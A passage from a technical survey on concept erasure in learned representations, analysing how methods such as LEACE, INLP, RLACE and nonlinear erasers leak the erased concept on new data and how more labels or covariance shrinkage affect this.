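For new patients, the attacker's training data and the test fold share the residual −Aξ within each group, so what the attacker learns in training also works on the test fold. When the eraser's fitting sample includes the test fold, the fold's mean difference becomes A(ξ_test − ξ), where ξ_test is the fold's own sampling error. This difference is uncorrelated with the residual, just as it was for a random half of the eraser's sample. The attacker's direction is therefore unrelated to the fold's mean difference on average, and the expected AUROC is about 0.5.

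The second setting also has a larger fitting sample, with about 143 tubes in the smaller group instead of 98. The larger sample alone could not explain the fall, because it would lower τ for that group from 7.9 to 5.4 and the reference AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.95.

LEACE's scores also fall, but by less. For RAD-DINO in the group without a collapsed lung, the score drops from 0.608 to 0.564. This drop of 0.044 reflects estimation error. The remaining 0.064 above chance reflects the choice of target, and more fitting data would not remove it, because LEACE made the tube classes' means equal over the whole release, not within each diagnosis.

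For CLIP embeddings of the faces, a linear attacker that knew the task attribute averaged 0.579 within the task groups after LEACE, and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest association. Here too, neither figure measures estimation error alone.

The exact sizes of the two parts are uncertain for the X-rays. The group without a collapsed lung has only 170 tube images, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.022 even if all the images were independent. DINOv2's 0.539 is therefore compatible with chance. He and colleagues also shuffled the tube labels in the attacker's training data to estimate how high their attack could score by luck within diagnosis groups. This gave a limit of 0.578, although it applied to a combination of linear and neural attackers and to both groups together. LEACE's remaining 0.564 is below this limit. The identity above implies that some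 leakage remains, but this experiment does not measure it precisely. The refit was exploratory, and the X-ray data, unlike the face data, had no sealed portion.

Still, fitting the eraser on the attacked records is a useful diagnostic for anyone who releases a fixed dataset and has labels for it. If an attack succeeds on new data but fails when the eraser's fitting sample includes the attacked records, the leak came from estimation. If it succeeds in both cases, the eraser has the wrong target or the attacker is using nonlinear information. For example, when He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the release, a neural network still scored between 0.655 and 0.662 within the diagnosis groups.

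### Why the prediction fails for the rare group

For the X-rays, the reference AUROC is much higher than the measured one. The table also gives the formula's prediction for a trained attacker with a quarter of the eraser's data, again assuming a strong concept. The measured ranges show the variation across encoders, and the X-ray results are for new patients.

| Data and eraser | Rarer class in the fitting sample | τ | Reference AUROC | Predicted for a trained attacker | Measured |
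|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, balanced attribute, LEACE | 46,600 | 0.033 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.538–0.554 (all attributes) |
| Faces, attribute at 5%, LEACE | 4,660 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.538–0.554 (all attributes) |
| X-rays with collapsed lung, TC-LEACE | 722 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.575–0.594 |
| X-rays without collapsed lung, TC-LEACE | 98 | 7.9 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.635–0.666 |

The attacker's sampling error accounts for about half of the gap between 0.98 and the measured score in the last row. The attacker had only about 24 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, far too few to find the residual direction in 768 dimensions.

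Much of the remaining gap may come from assuming a strong concept. When τ is 7.9, the sampling error is probably larger than the true mean difference, and the full formula then gives a smaller residual. Suppose an ideal linear reader could detect the tube in this group with an AUROC of 0.95 before erasure. Then ‖δ‖² is 5.4, the squared residual is 3.2 instead of 7.9, and the trained attacker's predicted score drops to 0.65. This matches the measurement, but the 0.95 is only an illustration. He and colleagues' linear attacker scored 0.822 within the diagnosis groups on unedited RAD-DINO embeddings, so the tube was easy to detect, but how well an ideal reader could have done is unknown.

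The attacker also had to use one set of weights for both groups. About 180 of its 205 tube images showed a collapsed lung, so the weights mainly reflect that group. Because the eraser's sampling errors in the two groups are independent, sharing weights must have lowered the attacker's score in the rare group. A separate attacker for each group might have done better or worse, since the one for the rare group would have had only those 24 positives.

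So the measured 0.65 is weak evidence of how well these patients are protected. An attacker with thousands of labelled X-rays from the rare group could find the residual direction much more accurately.

### A second sign of incomplete erasure

Estimation error also appears in how much erasure harms the task. LEACE forces any linear score to have the same average for images with and without a tube. 88% of the tube images show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so a good collapsed-lung score should be higher on average for the tube images. Equalising the averages makes treated collapsed lungs harder to detect. The linear collapsed-lung detector's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with LEACE, and to 0.865 with TC-LEACE, which does not impose this constraint.

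Comparisons between an image with a tube and an image without one accounted for 0.128 of LEACE's 0.176 loss. A formula from He and colleagues assumes that the class means are exactly equal, and it predicted a loss of 0.153 from these comparisons. The actual loss was smaller because the erasure was incomplete on new patients. Entering the measured difference between the classes' average scores into the formula reduced its error from 0.025 to 0.002.

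This matches their simulations, in which the formula was accurate at 625 examples per dimension but overestimated the loss at about 31. At the higher ratio, its largest error across 27 settings was 0.011, and heavy-tailed or skewed noise made little difference. The X-ray eraser had about 14 images per dimension and the face erasers about 121. On the faces, the formula's average error was below 0.003, partly because the loss itself was only 0.011 to 0.014.

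These results are less direct than a probe's score, but the detector has far more training labels than the attacker. They also show that a small drop in task performance can be a sign of leakage. When the concept and the task are associated, an eraser that leaks on new data harms task performance less than one that works.

### Other evidence

Two other studies compare in-sample and held-out leakage directly, and both found more leakage on held-out data, as He and colleagues did. One is the study by Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater mentioned at the start. In the other, Sharma and Khattar found that after LEACE, a linear predictor did no better than a constant on the eraser's fitting data but did better on held-out data.

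More often, researchers apply an eraser to new data and measure something other than leakage. In *C²U in RAG*, Duan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a document retrieval system from returning documents on an unwanted concept. Such a system finds documents whose embeddings are close to the query's. Two of their baselines were LEACE and iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it uses. They fitted each eraser on only 400 labelled examples, and the embeddings had 384, 768 or 1,024 dimensions, so d/n was between about 1 and 2.6.

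Theory predicts severe leakage in this range. Even with balanced classes, the reference AUROC for a strong concept would be between 0.92 and 0.99. Before erasure, 94.7% of concept-related queries in the experiment retrieved an unwanted document among the first five results. LEACE reduced that share by 9.1 percentage points on average, mostly because of a 36.6-point reduction on Amazon reviews. On three of the five datasets, LEACE reduced the share by less than random noise did. The share of queries unrelated to the concept that retrieved an unwanted document rose by 6.4 points after LEACE and 11.9 after INLP.

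Causes other than finite-sample leakage could explain these numbers equally well. Duan and colleagues edited only the queries, not the documents, so even a perfect eraser might not have changed which documents were closest. They also counted a single unwanted document in the first five results as a failure, which makes partial erasure hard to detect. The results don't follow the number of dimensions either. On Amazon reviews, LEACE had its smallest effect with the 384-dimensional encoder, which should have the least sampling error. But that encoder is also close to d = n, where the estimated covariance distorts the edit most, so it is unclear what order to expect. Training a linear probe on new labelled queries would have shown how much of the concept remained.

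In the language-model experiments in *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues fitted the eraser on one slice of 2²² tokens and evaluated it on another of the same size. On the second slice they measured the model's loss at predicting text, which shows how much the edit disturbed the model but not whether a probe could still recover the part of speech. With so many tokens, the leak is probably small for common tags, but it could be much larger for rare ones.

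They erased the concept at every layer in sequence, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers had already edited. On the fitting slice, the earlier erasers have therefore removed the concept exactly from each layer's input. On new text, some of the concept gets through, and the later erasers are applied to activations slightly different from those they were fitted on. The later erasers might remove most of what the earlier ones missed, or the leaks might accumulate. A held-out probe at each layer would show which happens, whereas a test at a single layer could not.

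Work on text collections leaves a different gap. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove a document's source or language, so that documents would group by topic. It fitted the eraser on a collection and applied it to that same collection. This design suits the purpose because the in-sample guarantee covers exactly the documents the researcher wants to compare. The improvements were often large. In one search for matching court summaries in German and Italian, the share of correct first results rose from 0.175 to 0.826.

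Fan and colleagues also recommend the method for documents without source labels. They applied two of their erasers to unrelated benchmarks and found that erasure generally did not harm retrieval and similarity scores, but they did not check whether it removed the source from new documents. One of these erasers was fitted on 2,613 congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles. If the two sources were equally common, the reference AUROC on new documents of the same kinds would be about 0.71 for the 384-dimensional encoder they used and 0.78 for the 768-dimensional one. If one source were more common, the AUROC would be higher.

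### Missing experiments

The direct evidence comes from a few studies, mostly of image embeddings, and only He and colleagues' results are detailed enough to compare with τ. Those results cover only a few combinations of sample size and class balance, which also differ in other ways, such as the encoder, the concept and the amount of data available to the attacker. Their confidence intervals account for variation in which people were in the test data, but not in which people the eraser and attackers were fitted on.

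The clearest test would plot leakage against the size of the eraser's fitting sample, keeping the encoder, concept and attacker fixed. Jin, Dong and colleagues plotted such a curve for simulated data, and it matched the formula well, but an equivalent curve for real representations is missing. A second curve, with the eraser fixed and the attacker's sample growing, would show how much more an attacker with more data could recover than the attacks reported so far.

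CelebA is large enough for both. With 23,300 photographs for the attacker and a strong, balanced attribute, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.89 for an eraser fitted on 1,000 photographs, 0.63 for 10,000 and 0.52 for 93,200. Repeating the experiment with one photograph per person, which allows at most 8,142 photographs, would also show how much of the leak comes from counting the same face many times.

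## Erasers that estimate more: iterative, adversarial and nonlinear methods

LEACE, mean projection and SAL each compute a single edit that makes the class means of the fitting sample exactly equal. Other erasers train something instead, such as a series of classifiers, an adversary or a neural network, and training rarely reaches exact equality. For any affine eraser r(x) = Ax + b, the population mean difference after erasure is

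Aδ = Aδ̂ − Aξ.

Aδ̂ is the difference that remains on the eraser's fitting sample. LEACE makes it zero, so only the sampling error remains. A trained eraser usually leaves both a nonzero Aδ̂ and some sampling error, and a larger fitting sample does not by itself shrink Aδ̂.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed INLP, the iterative method that served as a baseline in the retrieval experiment. It runs in a loop:

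1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and call its weights w.
2. Project out the direction of w by replacing each x with x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw). The classifier now gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and repeat, until no classifier beats the majority rate (the accuracy of always guessing the more common class).

Ravfogel and colleagues define erasure as successful on a finite set of labelled vectors when no linear classifier can predict the labels in that set more accurately than always guessing the most common label. They note that the method assumes a large training set from the same distribution as the test data.

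INLP usually needs many rounds even to erase a concept from its own training set, so poor generalization to held-out data cannot be the only reason it needs them. A typical linear classifier's weights point along Σ⁻¹δ, while the class means differ along δ. Deleting the Σ⁻¹δ direction therefore removes the whole mean difference only if the two directions coincide.

The earlier example with X₂ = X₁ + Z shows what happens when they do not. The best classifier uses X₂ − X₁, which equals Z, so it is always right. Projecting out its direction sets both coordinates to X₁ + Z/2. The class means of this value still differ by 1, and a new classifier can be right 75% of the time. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which removes X₁ too. LEACE and mean projection each delete one direction and keep X₁. These are population values, so none of this is due to sampling error. *Linear Adversarial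 Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for least-squares regression on a sample, where INLP's first direction generally differs from the one whose deletion would be enough.

Sampling error makes every round of INLP less accurate. LEACE deletes δ̂ regardless of the estimated covariance, but INLP deletes something close to Σ̂⁻¹δ̂, so errors in the estimated covariance also change the direction it deletes. Suppose the classes are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and INLP uses least-squares classifiers. With unlimited data, one round would be enough. With n examples in d dimensions, the squared sine of the angle between Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ and δ̂ is about d/n, so one round leaves that share of the squared mean difference on the fitting sample. For d = 768, 10,000 balanced examples and a concept with an ideal AUROC of 0.95, mean projection lowers the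 AUROC on new data to 0.65, and one round of INLP lowers it to 0.72. Because the concept occupies a single direction, later rounds only correct for noise in the estimates.

The details of the loop can also reduce the number of examples behind each direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that if the classifier is a support vector machine, many points deep inside their own class have no influence on w. In an experiment on biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, because they wanted to hide gender within professions too. Their training set had 255,710 biographies and 28 professions, an average of about 9,100 per profession. For BERT embeddings, that is about 12 examples per dimension in each round, compared with 333 for the full training set.

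The analyst must also choose the number of rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a fixed number, such as 35 for GloVe vectors and 300 for BERT embeddings of the biographies. An analyst could instead stop when accuracy on a validation set falls to the majority rate. The returned projection then depends on the validation labels, so the validation set is part of the fit.

This rule has a more serious flaw if each round's classifier trains on the fitting sample. Like any probe trained on the eraser's own sample, the classifier scores at about the majority rate once Aδ̂ is close to zero, so the loop stops no matter how much the eraser leaks on new data. A better stopping test trains a separate classifier on one part of the validation set and scores it on the rest.

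Many rounds can delete a large share of a representation's dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues tested how much BERT relies on part of speech by using INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech classes. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than the majority rate. The LEACE method deleted 17 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues warn that with hundreds of dimensions gone, it is hard to attribute a change in the model's behaviour to the concept.

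### A minimax game solved approximately

Instead of deleting the direction that best predicts the concept, an eraser can look for the direction whose deletion does most harm to the best predictor. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues express this as a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θᵀPxᵢ).

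The game trains the predictor to minimize the total loss and the projection to maximize it. For squared error, the game has an exact solution in which the projection deletes the cross-covariance direction, which is δ̂ for centred data and a binary concept.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" finds no closed form for logistic loss, so it develops a relaxed method called RLACE. Orthogonal projections are hard to search over because they do not form a convex set, so RLACE searches a larger, convex set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates gradient steps for the classifier's parameters θ and the matrix P, then rounds P to a true projection.

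*LEACE* later proved that linear guardedness requires equal class means. This also determines the exact solution for logistic loss if the predictor has a constant term. A projection that deletes one direction can make the means equal only by deleting δ̂, so the exact one-direction solution is mean projection, with the same leak on new data.

An approximate solution adds the error Aδ̂. Suppose RLACE finds a direction 5 degrees away from δ̂, in units where the within-class covariance is the identity. For a concept with an ideal AUROC of 0.95, this error alone would leave an AUROC of about 0.56, even with unlimited data. Erasing a stronger concept requires greater precision, because the same angle leaves a larger difference between the class means.

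Even an exact equilibrium would guard only the training sample, and alternating gradient steps may not reach it. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the objective did not converge smoothly. During training, they repeatedly froze the projection, trained a classifier to convergence and evaluated it on the development set, then kept the projection that worked best. With GloVe, they did this every 1,000 batches in a run of 50,000 iterations. The 3,150 development words therefore count as fitting data, because they were used to choose among dozens of projections.

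RLACE needed far fewer directions than INLP in the reported experiments. The table gives results for BERT embeddings of biographies, reduced to 300 dimensions. RLACE was fitted on 100,000 biographies and tested on 98,344 others.

| Eraser | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
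| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Majority guess | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

These accuracies show that RLACE removed most of the linear information, but a small leak would not show up in them. With 300 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the reference AUROC for an exact eraser is 0.53, and an ideal linear reader would beat the majority guess by only about 0.3 percentage points. On GloVe, RLACE had only 7,350 training words, and an ideal linear reader could reach about 58% accuracy on new words. Measured accuracy fell to almost 50%, but a probe trained on those same 7,350 words would score about 50% regardless of the leak.

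**Adversaries inside the model.** Training a neural network against an adversary can fail in another way, because new classifiers may still recover the concept after the adversary fails. As a baseline, Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while making an attached gender classifier fail. That classifier's accuracy fell below 55% during training, but new classifiers predicted gender from the finished model's representations with more than 99% accuracy at test time.

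Sampling error probably does not explain such a large gap. The model had learned to prevent one adversary, trained alongside it, from predicting gender, but a different adversary could still recover most of the gender information. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), classifiers likewise recovered a protected attribute from the last hidden layer with 84% to 85% accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 67% after INLP. An audit therefore needs new probes as well as new data.

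### Matching covariances as well as means

*Representation Surgery* (2024) matches the class covariances as well as the means, because a quadratic probe could otherwise use differences in covariance. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) uses optimal transport to derive a quadratic version of LEACE, which gives every class the same mean and covariance with the smallest expected change to the data. Each class has its own map, so the eraser needs an example's class label before it can edit the example.

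A quadratic eraser for a binary concept estimates a covariance matrix for each class. In d dimensions, each matrix has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries. If a class has d or fewer examples, its sample covariance is singular, and the formula for the eraser's map no longer applies directly because it assumes non-singular covariances.

The cost in leakage follows from a calculation like the one for τ. Take Gaussian classes in units where both covariances are the identity, and let n be much larger than d. In one class with n_c examples, the squared errors of all the covariance entries add up to about d(d+1)/n_c. After erasure, the class covariances on new data differ by a matrix E, which contains the errors from both classes. Its squared entries add up to about d(d+1)/(n p(1−p)). An ideal quadratic reader can use the score xᵀEx, which separates the classes by a squared distance, in standard deviations,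 of half that sum:

[d(d+1)/2] / (n p(1−p)).

This is τ with d(d+1)/2 in place of d − 1. With 100,000 balanced examples, the reference AUROC is 0.55 for a linear reader and 0.99 for a quadratic one. Lowering the quadratic reader's AUROC to 0.55 would take about 38 million examples.

A trained quadratic probe also has to estimate E, but with 100,000 examples of its own it would still reach about 0.96. The eraser can even create this leak when the class covariances are initially equal, because its separate maps would make them different on new data, just as oracle LEACE can add a difference in means.

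A nonlinear eraser can estimate less. The strongest version of *MANCE* starts with LEACE and then deletes only the two leading eigenvectors of the difference between the class covariances. But sampling noise can hide the right eigenvectors. With 10,000 balanced examples in 768 whitened dimensions, random matrix theory suggests that a direction will not stand out unless its variance differs between the classes by more than about half the typical variance.

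### Nonlinear erasers

Full nonlinear guardedness requires the erased representation to be statistically independent of the concept, so that no predictor can predict the concept from it better than a constant does. The methods below aim for this by minimising a measure of dependence or by removing any information about the concept that a trained network can detect.

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), trains an orthogonal projection, so the eraser is still linear. It chooses which r dimensions to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes. This measure compares the average similarity of examples within each class with the average similarity across classes. With a Gaussian similarity function, its population value is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

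LEOPARD trains d × r numbers, so keeping 384 of 768 dimensions means training 294,912, about as many as the distinct entries in a covariance matrix. It minimises a discrepancy estimated from the sample, and a low value does not force the class means to match exactly, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that applies LEACE first. They divided their data into training, validation and test sets, putting a quarter of the 399,423 biographies, for example, into the test set. They also prove a result about the error from rounding the learned matrix to a true projection, but it does not cover the step from the sample to new data.

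*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, which edits representations with a neural network. It trains a sequence of encoders, each on the adjusted output of the one before. Each encoder minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the label. If the functions must be linear, this sum is the squared length of the cross-covariance, which LEACE makes zero.

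A population HSIC of zero implies independence for a suitable choice of functions, but the encoders are trained on only an estimate from n examples. Akbari and colleagues explain that the smoothness limit is essential because a sufficiently complicated function can find a relation in a finite sample even when the variables are independent. Their estimator also tends to be above zero for independent variables, so an encoder that pushes it below its typical value for independent data is fitting chance features of the sample, as LEACE does when it makes the sample cross-covariance exactly zero. Akbari and colleagues tested the method by training nonlinear adversaries to recover gender from the erased biographies.

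*MANCE* uses a loop closer to INLP's. It trains a neural probe, moves each representation along the probe's gradient to weaken the prediction, and retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds. For each example, it finds the nearest unedited representations, estimates the main directions in which they vary, and restricts the move to those directions. It therefore estimates a small subspace around every example in addition to the probes. An overfitted probe can classify a training example correctly because of details that don't recur in new data, and its gradient at that example is then a poor guide to editing new ones.

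Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, who developed *MANCE*, define leakage as a probe's performance on the test set and report results for 119 combinations of data, model and concept. Their theory is a hypothesis that edits that stay close to natural representations should do less damage to other information. It does not bound leakage, either for the population or for the trained map.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce the erased representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original from that representation and the concept label. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can drop the concept without making reconstruction impossible.

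They prove that the erased representation keeps as much of the original information as any independent representation can, if reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept in the population. The proof assumes that each original representation comes from the concept and a second factor independent of it. For example, gender and profession would violate this assumption if a larger share of nurses than of surgeons in the data were women. In a simulation, small violations caused only small losses.

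Simai and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover the training procedure, which uses finite-sample estimates and is "not guaranteed to reach the ideal population conditions". They assess the trained map with held-out dependence tests and nonlinear probes.

A similar gap appears in *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026). Its ideal eraser gives each class its own invertible map onto a common distribution. This requires the class of every example, so the theory assumes a perfect concept predictor. The practical version fits the maps with true labels but uses predicted labels to choose which map to apply. Saillenfest shows that every wrong prediction makes the classes match less well, so they don't fully converge to the common distribution. If the predictor overfits, it makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, so the eraser will also look better on the training data, just as LEACE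 does when R̂² is inflated.

### Must a more flexible eraser generalize worse?

The quadratic calculation and the X-ray results both support the intuition that an eraser that estimates more must leak more on new data. In the X-ray results, TC-LEACE, which estimates more directions than LEACE, leaked more on new patients in the group with few chest tubes.

The number of quantities an eraser fits is nevertheless a poor guide to how much it leaks on new data. LEACE estimates a whole covariance matrix that mean projection does not need, yet both leak the same amount to an ideal linear reader. Deleting extra dimensions can even reduce the leak. In the running example of 10,000 balanced examples in 768 dimensions, deleting δ̂ leaves an AUROC of 0.65. Also deleting 383 random directions removes about half of the squared residual and lowers the AUROC to 0.61. This is not worthwhile, because it also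 removes half of the other information, but it does not make the eraser generalize worse. LEOPARD's projection also only deletes dimensions, so when it follows LEACE, it cannot increase what an ideal reader recovers, however badly it overfits.

Leakage depends more on how far chance patterns in the labels can change the output in ways that a reader can detect. A quadratic eraser has a separate map for each class, so every error in its covariances creates a difference between the classes that a reader can use. Errors in LEACE's covariance only change how far points move along δ̂, which such a reader cannot use.

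A larger gap between fitting data and new data also doesn't necessarily mean more leakage on new data. After LEACE, neural attackers in the face experiment scored 0.86 to 0.90 on new people. A hypothetical nonlinear eraser that held them to 0.55 on its fitting sample and 0.70 on new people would generalize badly, but it would still protect new people from those attackers better than LEACE did.

Kernel methods, which apply linear erasure to nonlinear features of the representation, fail in a different way. *LEACE* notes earlier findings that an eraser fitted with one kernel does not work well against probes that use other kernels. A larger fitting sample would not solve this, because the eraser was not designed to stop those probes.

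If a neural probe recovers the concept from new data, the eraser may have overfitted, or its training may never have removed the concept from the fitting sample. A test score alone cannot distinguish the two. An evaluator could instead train a new probe on a separate group of people, then score it on both the eraser's fitting sample and a test sample. A higher score on the test sample would point to overfitting, while equally high scores would point to a failure to remove the concept. Running this test on nonlinear erasers, with fitting samples of several sizes, would show whether their extra flexibility, on balance, increases leakage on new data.

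## What reduces leakage on new data

LEACE and its relatives leak to an ideal linear reader because δ̂ points in a slightly wrong direction. More labels make that direction more accurate. Several other common remedies improve other things, such as the size of the edit or its numerical accuracy, but don't reduce this leak.

### More labels, especially for the rarer class

The approximation for the squared residual is easier to use when written with reciprocals:

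1/‖Aδ‖² ≈ 1/‖δ‖² + n p(1−p)/(d−1).

For a given class balance, every labelled example adds the same amount to the right-hand side. If the concept is strong, the first term is negligible, and the reference AUROC falls to a chosen level a when

n ≈ (d−1) / (2 p(1−p) [Φ⁻¹(a)]²).

The table applies this to 768 dimensions.

| Target reference AUROC | Labels needed, balanced classes | Labels needed, 5% positives | Positives among the latter |
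|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10,300 | 54,400 | 2,700 |
| 0.60 | 23,900 | 126,000 | 6,300 |
| 0.55 | 97,100 | 511,000 | 25,600 |
| 0.52 | 610,000 | 3.2 million | 160,000 |

With 4,096 dimensions, a target AUROC of 0.55 requires 519,000 balanced labels. A weak concept needs somewhat fewer labels because there is less of it to erase. With 768 dimensions, if the ideal AUROC is 0.60 before erasure, about 73,000 balanced labels reduce it to 0.55.

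When positives are rare, labelling more positives reduces leakage more than labelling the same number of random examples. In the earlier sample of 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, the reference AUROC is 0.82. Labelling another 1,000 examples at random adds about 50 positives and lowers it to 0.80. Adding 1,000 positives instead lowers it to 0.71. The extra positives do not bias δ̂, because the eraser averages each class separately.

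The added positives must resemble the ones the eraser will be applied to later. If an analyst finds them with a keyword search, δ̂ converges to the mean difference for positives that contain the keyword, and collecting more the same way does not correct this. Copying the existing positives, or giving them more weight, adds no information and leaves τ unchanged. If an attribute stays the same across a person's photographs, more photographs of the same people add little, because most of the error comes from which people are in the sample.

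He et al. advise collecting enough samples for every combination of diagnosis and concept when erasing within diagnosis groups. Their experiments required at least 50 fitting images per combination. That is enough to run the method but far too few to control the leak, since with 50 positives τ is at least 15 and the reference AUROC exceeds 0.99. Only about 1% of their X-rays without a collapsed lung show a chest tube, so reaching a reference AUROC of 0.55 in that group would take about 2.3 million such images, and the dataset has 16,041.

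### Erasing again with fresh labels

Fitting a second eraser on new data and applying it after the first reduces leakage, but no more than fitting one eraser on all the labeled data at once.

Suppose an analyst splits n examples into two halves with the same class balance. The first eraser, fitted on one half, has twice the sampling error of an eraser fitted on everything, so

1/‖ρ₁‖² ≈ 1/‖δ‖² + 1/(2τ),

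where ρ₁ is the residual after the first pass and τ is the value for all n examples. The second eraser treats ρ₁ as the mean difference to remove. It also has an error of 2τ, so it leaves a residual ρ₂ with

1/‖ρ₂‖² ≈ 1/‖ρ₁‖² + 1/(2τ) ≈ 1/‖δ‖² + 1/τ.

A single fit on all n examples leaves the same amount of leakage. In the running example, with 10,000 balanced examples, the reference AUROC is 0.71 after the first pass and 0.65 after the second.

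In whitened units, the two passes together delete the plane that contains both estimates, δ̂₁ and δ̂₂. This plane includes their average, which is the direction that a single fit would delete. The other direction in the plane is their difference, δ̂₁ − δ̂₂ = ξ₁ − ξ₂, which is sampling noise unrelated to the error in the average. The second pass therefore deletes an extra dimension but barely reduces the residual. Ten passes on tenths of the data would delete ten dimensions and leave about the same residual.

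A second pass makes sense when the first fitting sample is no longer available, for example because a hospital had to delete it. Even then, a single fit may be possible from stored averages. The LeaceFitter object in EleutherAI's package keeps covariance and cross-covariance statistics and updates them as batches arrive. The README suggests discarding this object once the eraser exists, because its memory use grows with d². In 768 dimensions, the covariance matrix takes less than 5 megabytes in double precision, so keeping it is practical if more labels may arrive.

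### Shrinking the covariance estimate

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance matrix S with a weighted sum

αS + βΣ₀,

where the target Σ₀ is a simpler matrix chosen in advance, often a multiple of the identity. The result is biased towards the target but less noisy than S.

Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013), in *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*, derived the weights that minimise the total squared error of the matrix entries when d and n grow in proportion. Writing ‖·‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, their estimates are

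α = 1 − (tr S)² ‖Σ₀‖² / ( n [ ‖S‖² ‖Σ₀‖² − (tr SΣ₀)² ] ),

β = (1−α) tr(SΣ₀) / ‖Σ₀‖².

These expressions simplify if the target is the identity multiplied by v, the average eigenvalue of S. Then β = 1 − α, and

α = 1 − (d/n) v²/s²,

where s² is the variance of the eigenvalues of S. Sampling error adds about (d/n)v² to this variance, so 1 − α is the share of the eigenvalues' spread that comes from noise. With a fixed dimension and a growing sample, α approaches 1 and shrinkage fades out.

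Bodnar and colleagues tested this on simulated data whose true eigenvalues were split equally among 0.1, 5 and 10. For d/n = 1/3, the theoretical α is 0.66, and shrinkage removes about 34% of the squared error in S. For d/n = 2, α is 0.24 and shrinkage removes about 76%. As the dimension grew, both their estimator and an older one, published by Ledoit and Wolf in 2004, soon came close to the best possible weights. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates the noise in S from how widely the outer products of single examples scatter around S, and it never puts a negative weight on S. In scikit-learn, the function *ledoit_wolf_shrinkage* returns the method's weight on the target.

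A better shrinkage target helps further. When Bodnar and colleagues used a target that reflected the three blocks of eigenvalues, performance improved by about 40% at d/n = 1/3 and about 20% at d/n = 2. On daily stock returns, where the true covariance is unknown, shrinkage to the identity lowered the largest eigenvalue and raised the smallest. Raising the smallest matters more for LEACE, because whitening divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues.

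LEACE's software package adopted shrinkage in June 2023. The GitHub note *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation* (norabelrose, 2023) reported that the package used a variant of the Ledoit–Wolf method to make covariance estimates "robust to small sample sizes". A follow-up comment reported a switch to the formula by Bodnar and colleagues, with a multiple of the identity matrix as the target. EleutherAI's repository for the package received changes until at least January 2025, and its README does not mention shrinkage, so it is worth checking the setting in the installed version.

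Shrinkage preserves exact erasure on the fitting sample. As an earlier section showed, LEACE erases that sample exactly with any invertible matrix in place of the covariance, and shrinking the covariance toward a positive definite target makes it invertible even when d exceeds n.

The guarantee depends little on the covariance estimate, as an error in the code first posted in the GitHub note shows. The code squared each entry of the covariance matrix, but the formula needs the matrix multiplied by itself. If every coordinate has the same variance, this error makes the code discard S and use only the target. LEACE then becomes mean projection, which would still pass a test on the fitting sample.

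Whatever the value of α, the eraser still deletes the direction of δ̂ on new data, so an ideal linear reader recovers as much as before. In the six-point example, S is already a multiple of the identity, so shrinkage would change nothing and the residual of (0.8, −1.6) would remain.

Shrinkage reduces the unnecessary part of the edit. With 1,000 examples in 768 dimensions, the estimated covariance can stretch a new representation by a factor of about 2.1. If the true within-class covariance is a multiple of the identity, α is close to 0 and the factor drops to about 1. The reference AUROC is 0.89 with or without shrinkage.

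Neural network activations usually have much more unequal variances, which makes α close to 1. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, α is 0.97 for the same sample. The remaining 3% weight on the target is still useful near d = n, where some sample eigenvalues are almost zero, because it raises them by nearly a quarter of the smallest true variance.

The automatic choice of α can be poor for erasure for two reasons. First, Bodnar and colleagues minimise error in the covariance, while LEACE uses its inverse. *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (2013) derives separate weights for the inverse. Second, n in these formulas is the number of independent examples. If n were set to the token count for 4.2 million tokens from 2,048 documents, the formula would apply almost no shrinkage, even if there were too few documents to estimate the covariance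 well. The note on GitHub reports no measurements of erasure before and after the change, so the case for shrinkage in LEACE rests on theory and on tests of covariance estimates.

### Unlabelled data

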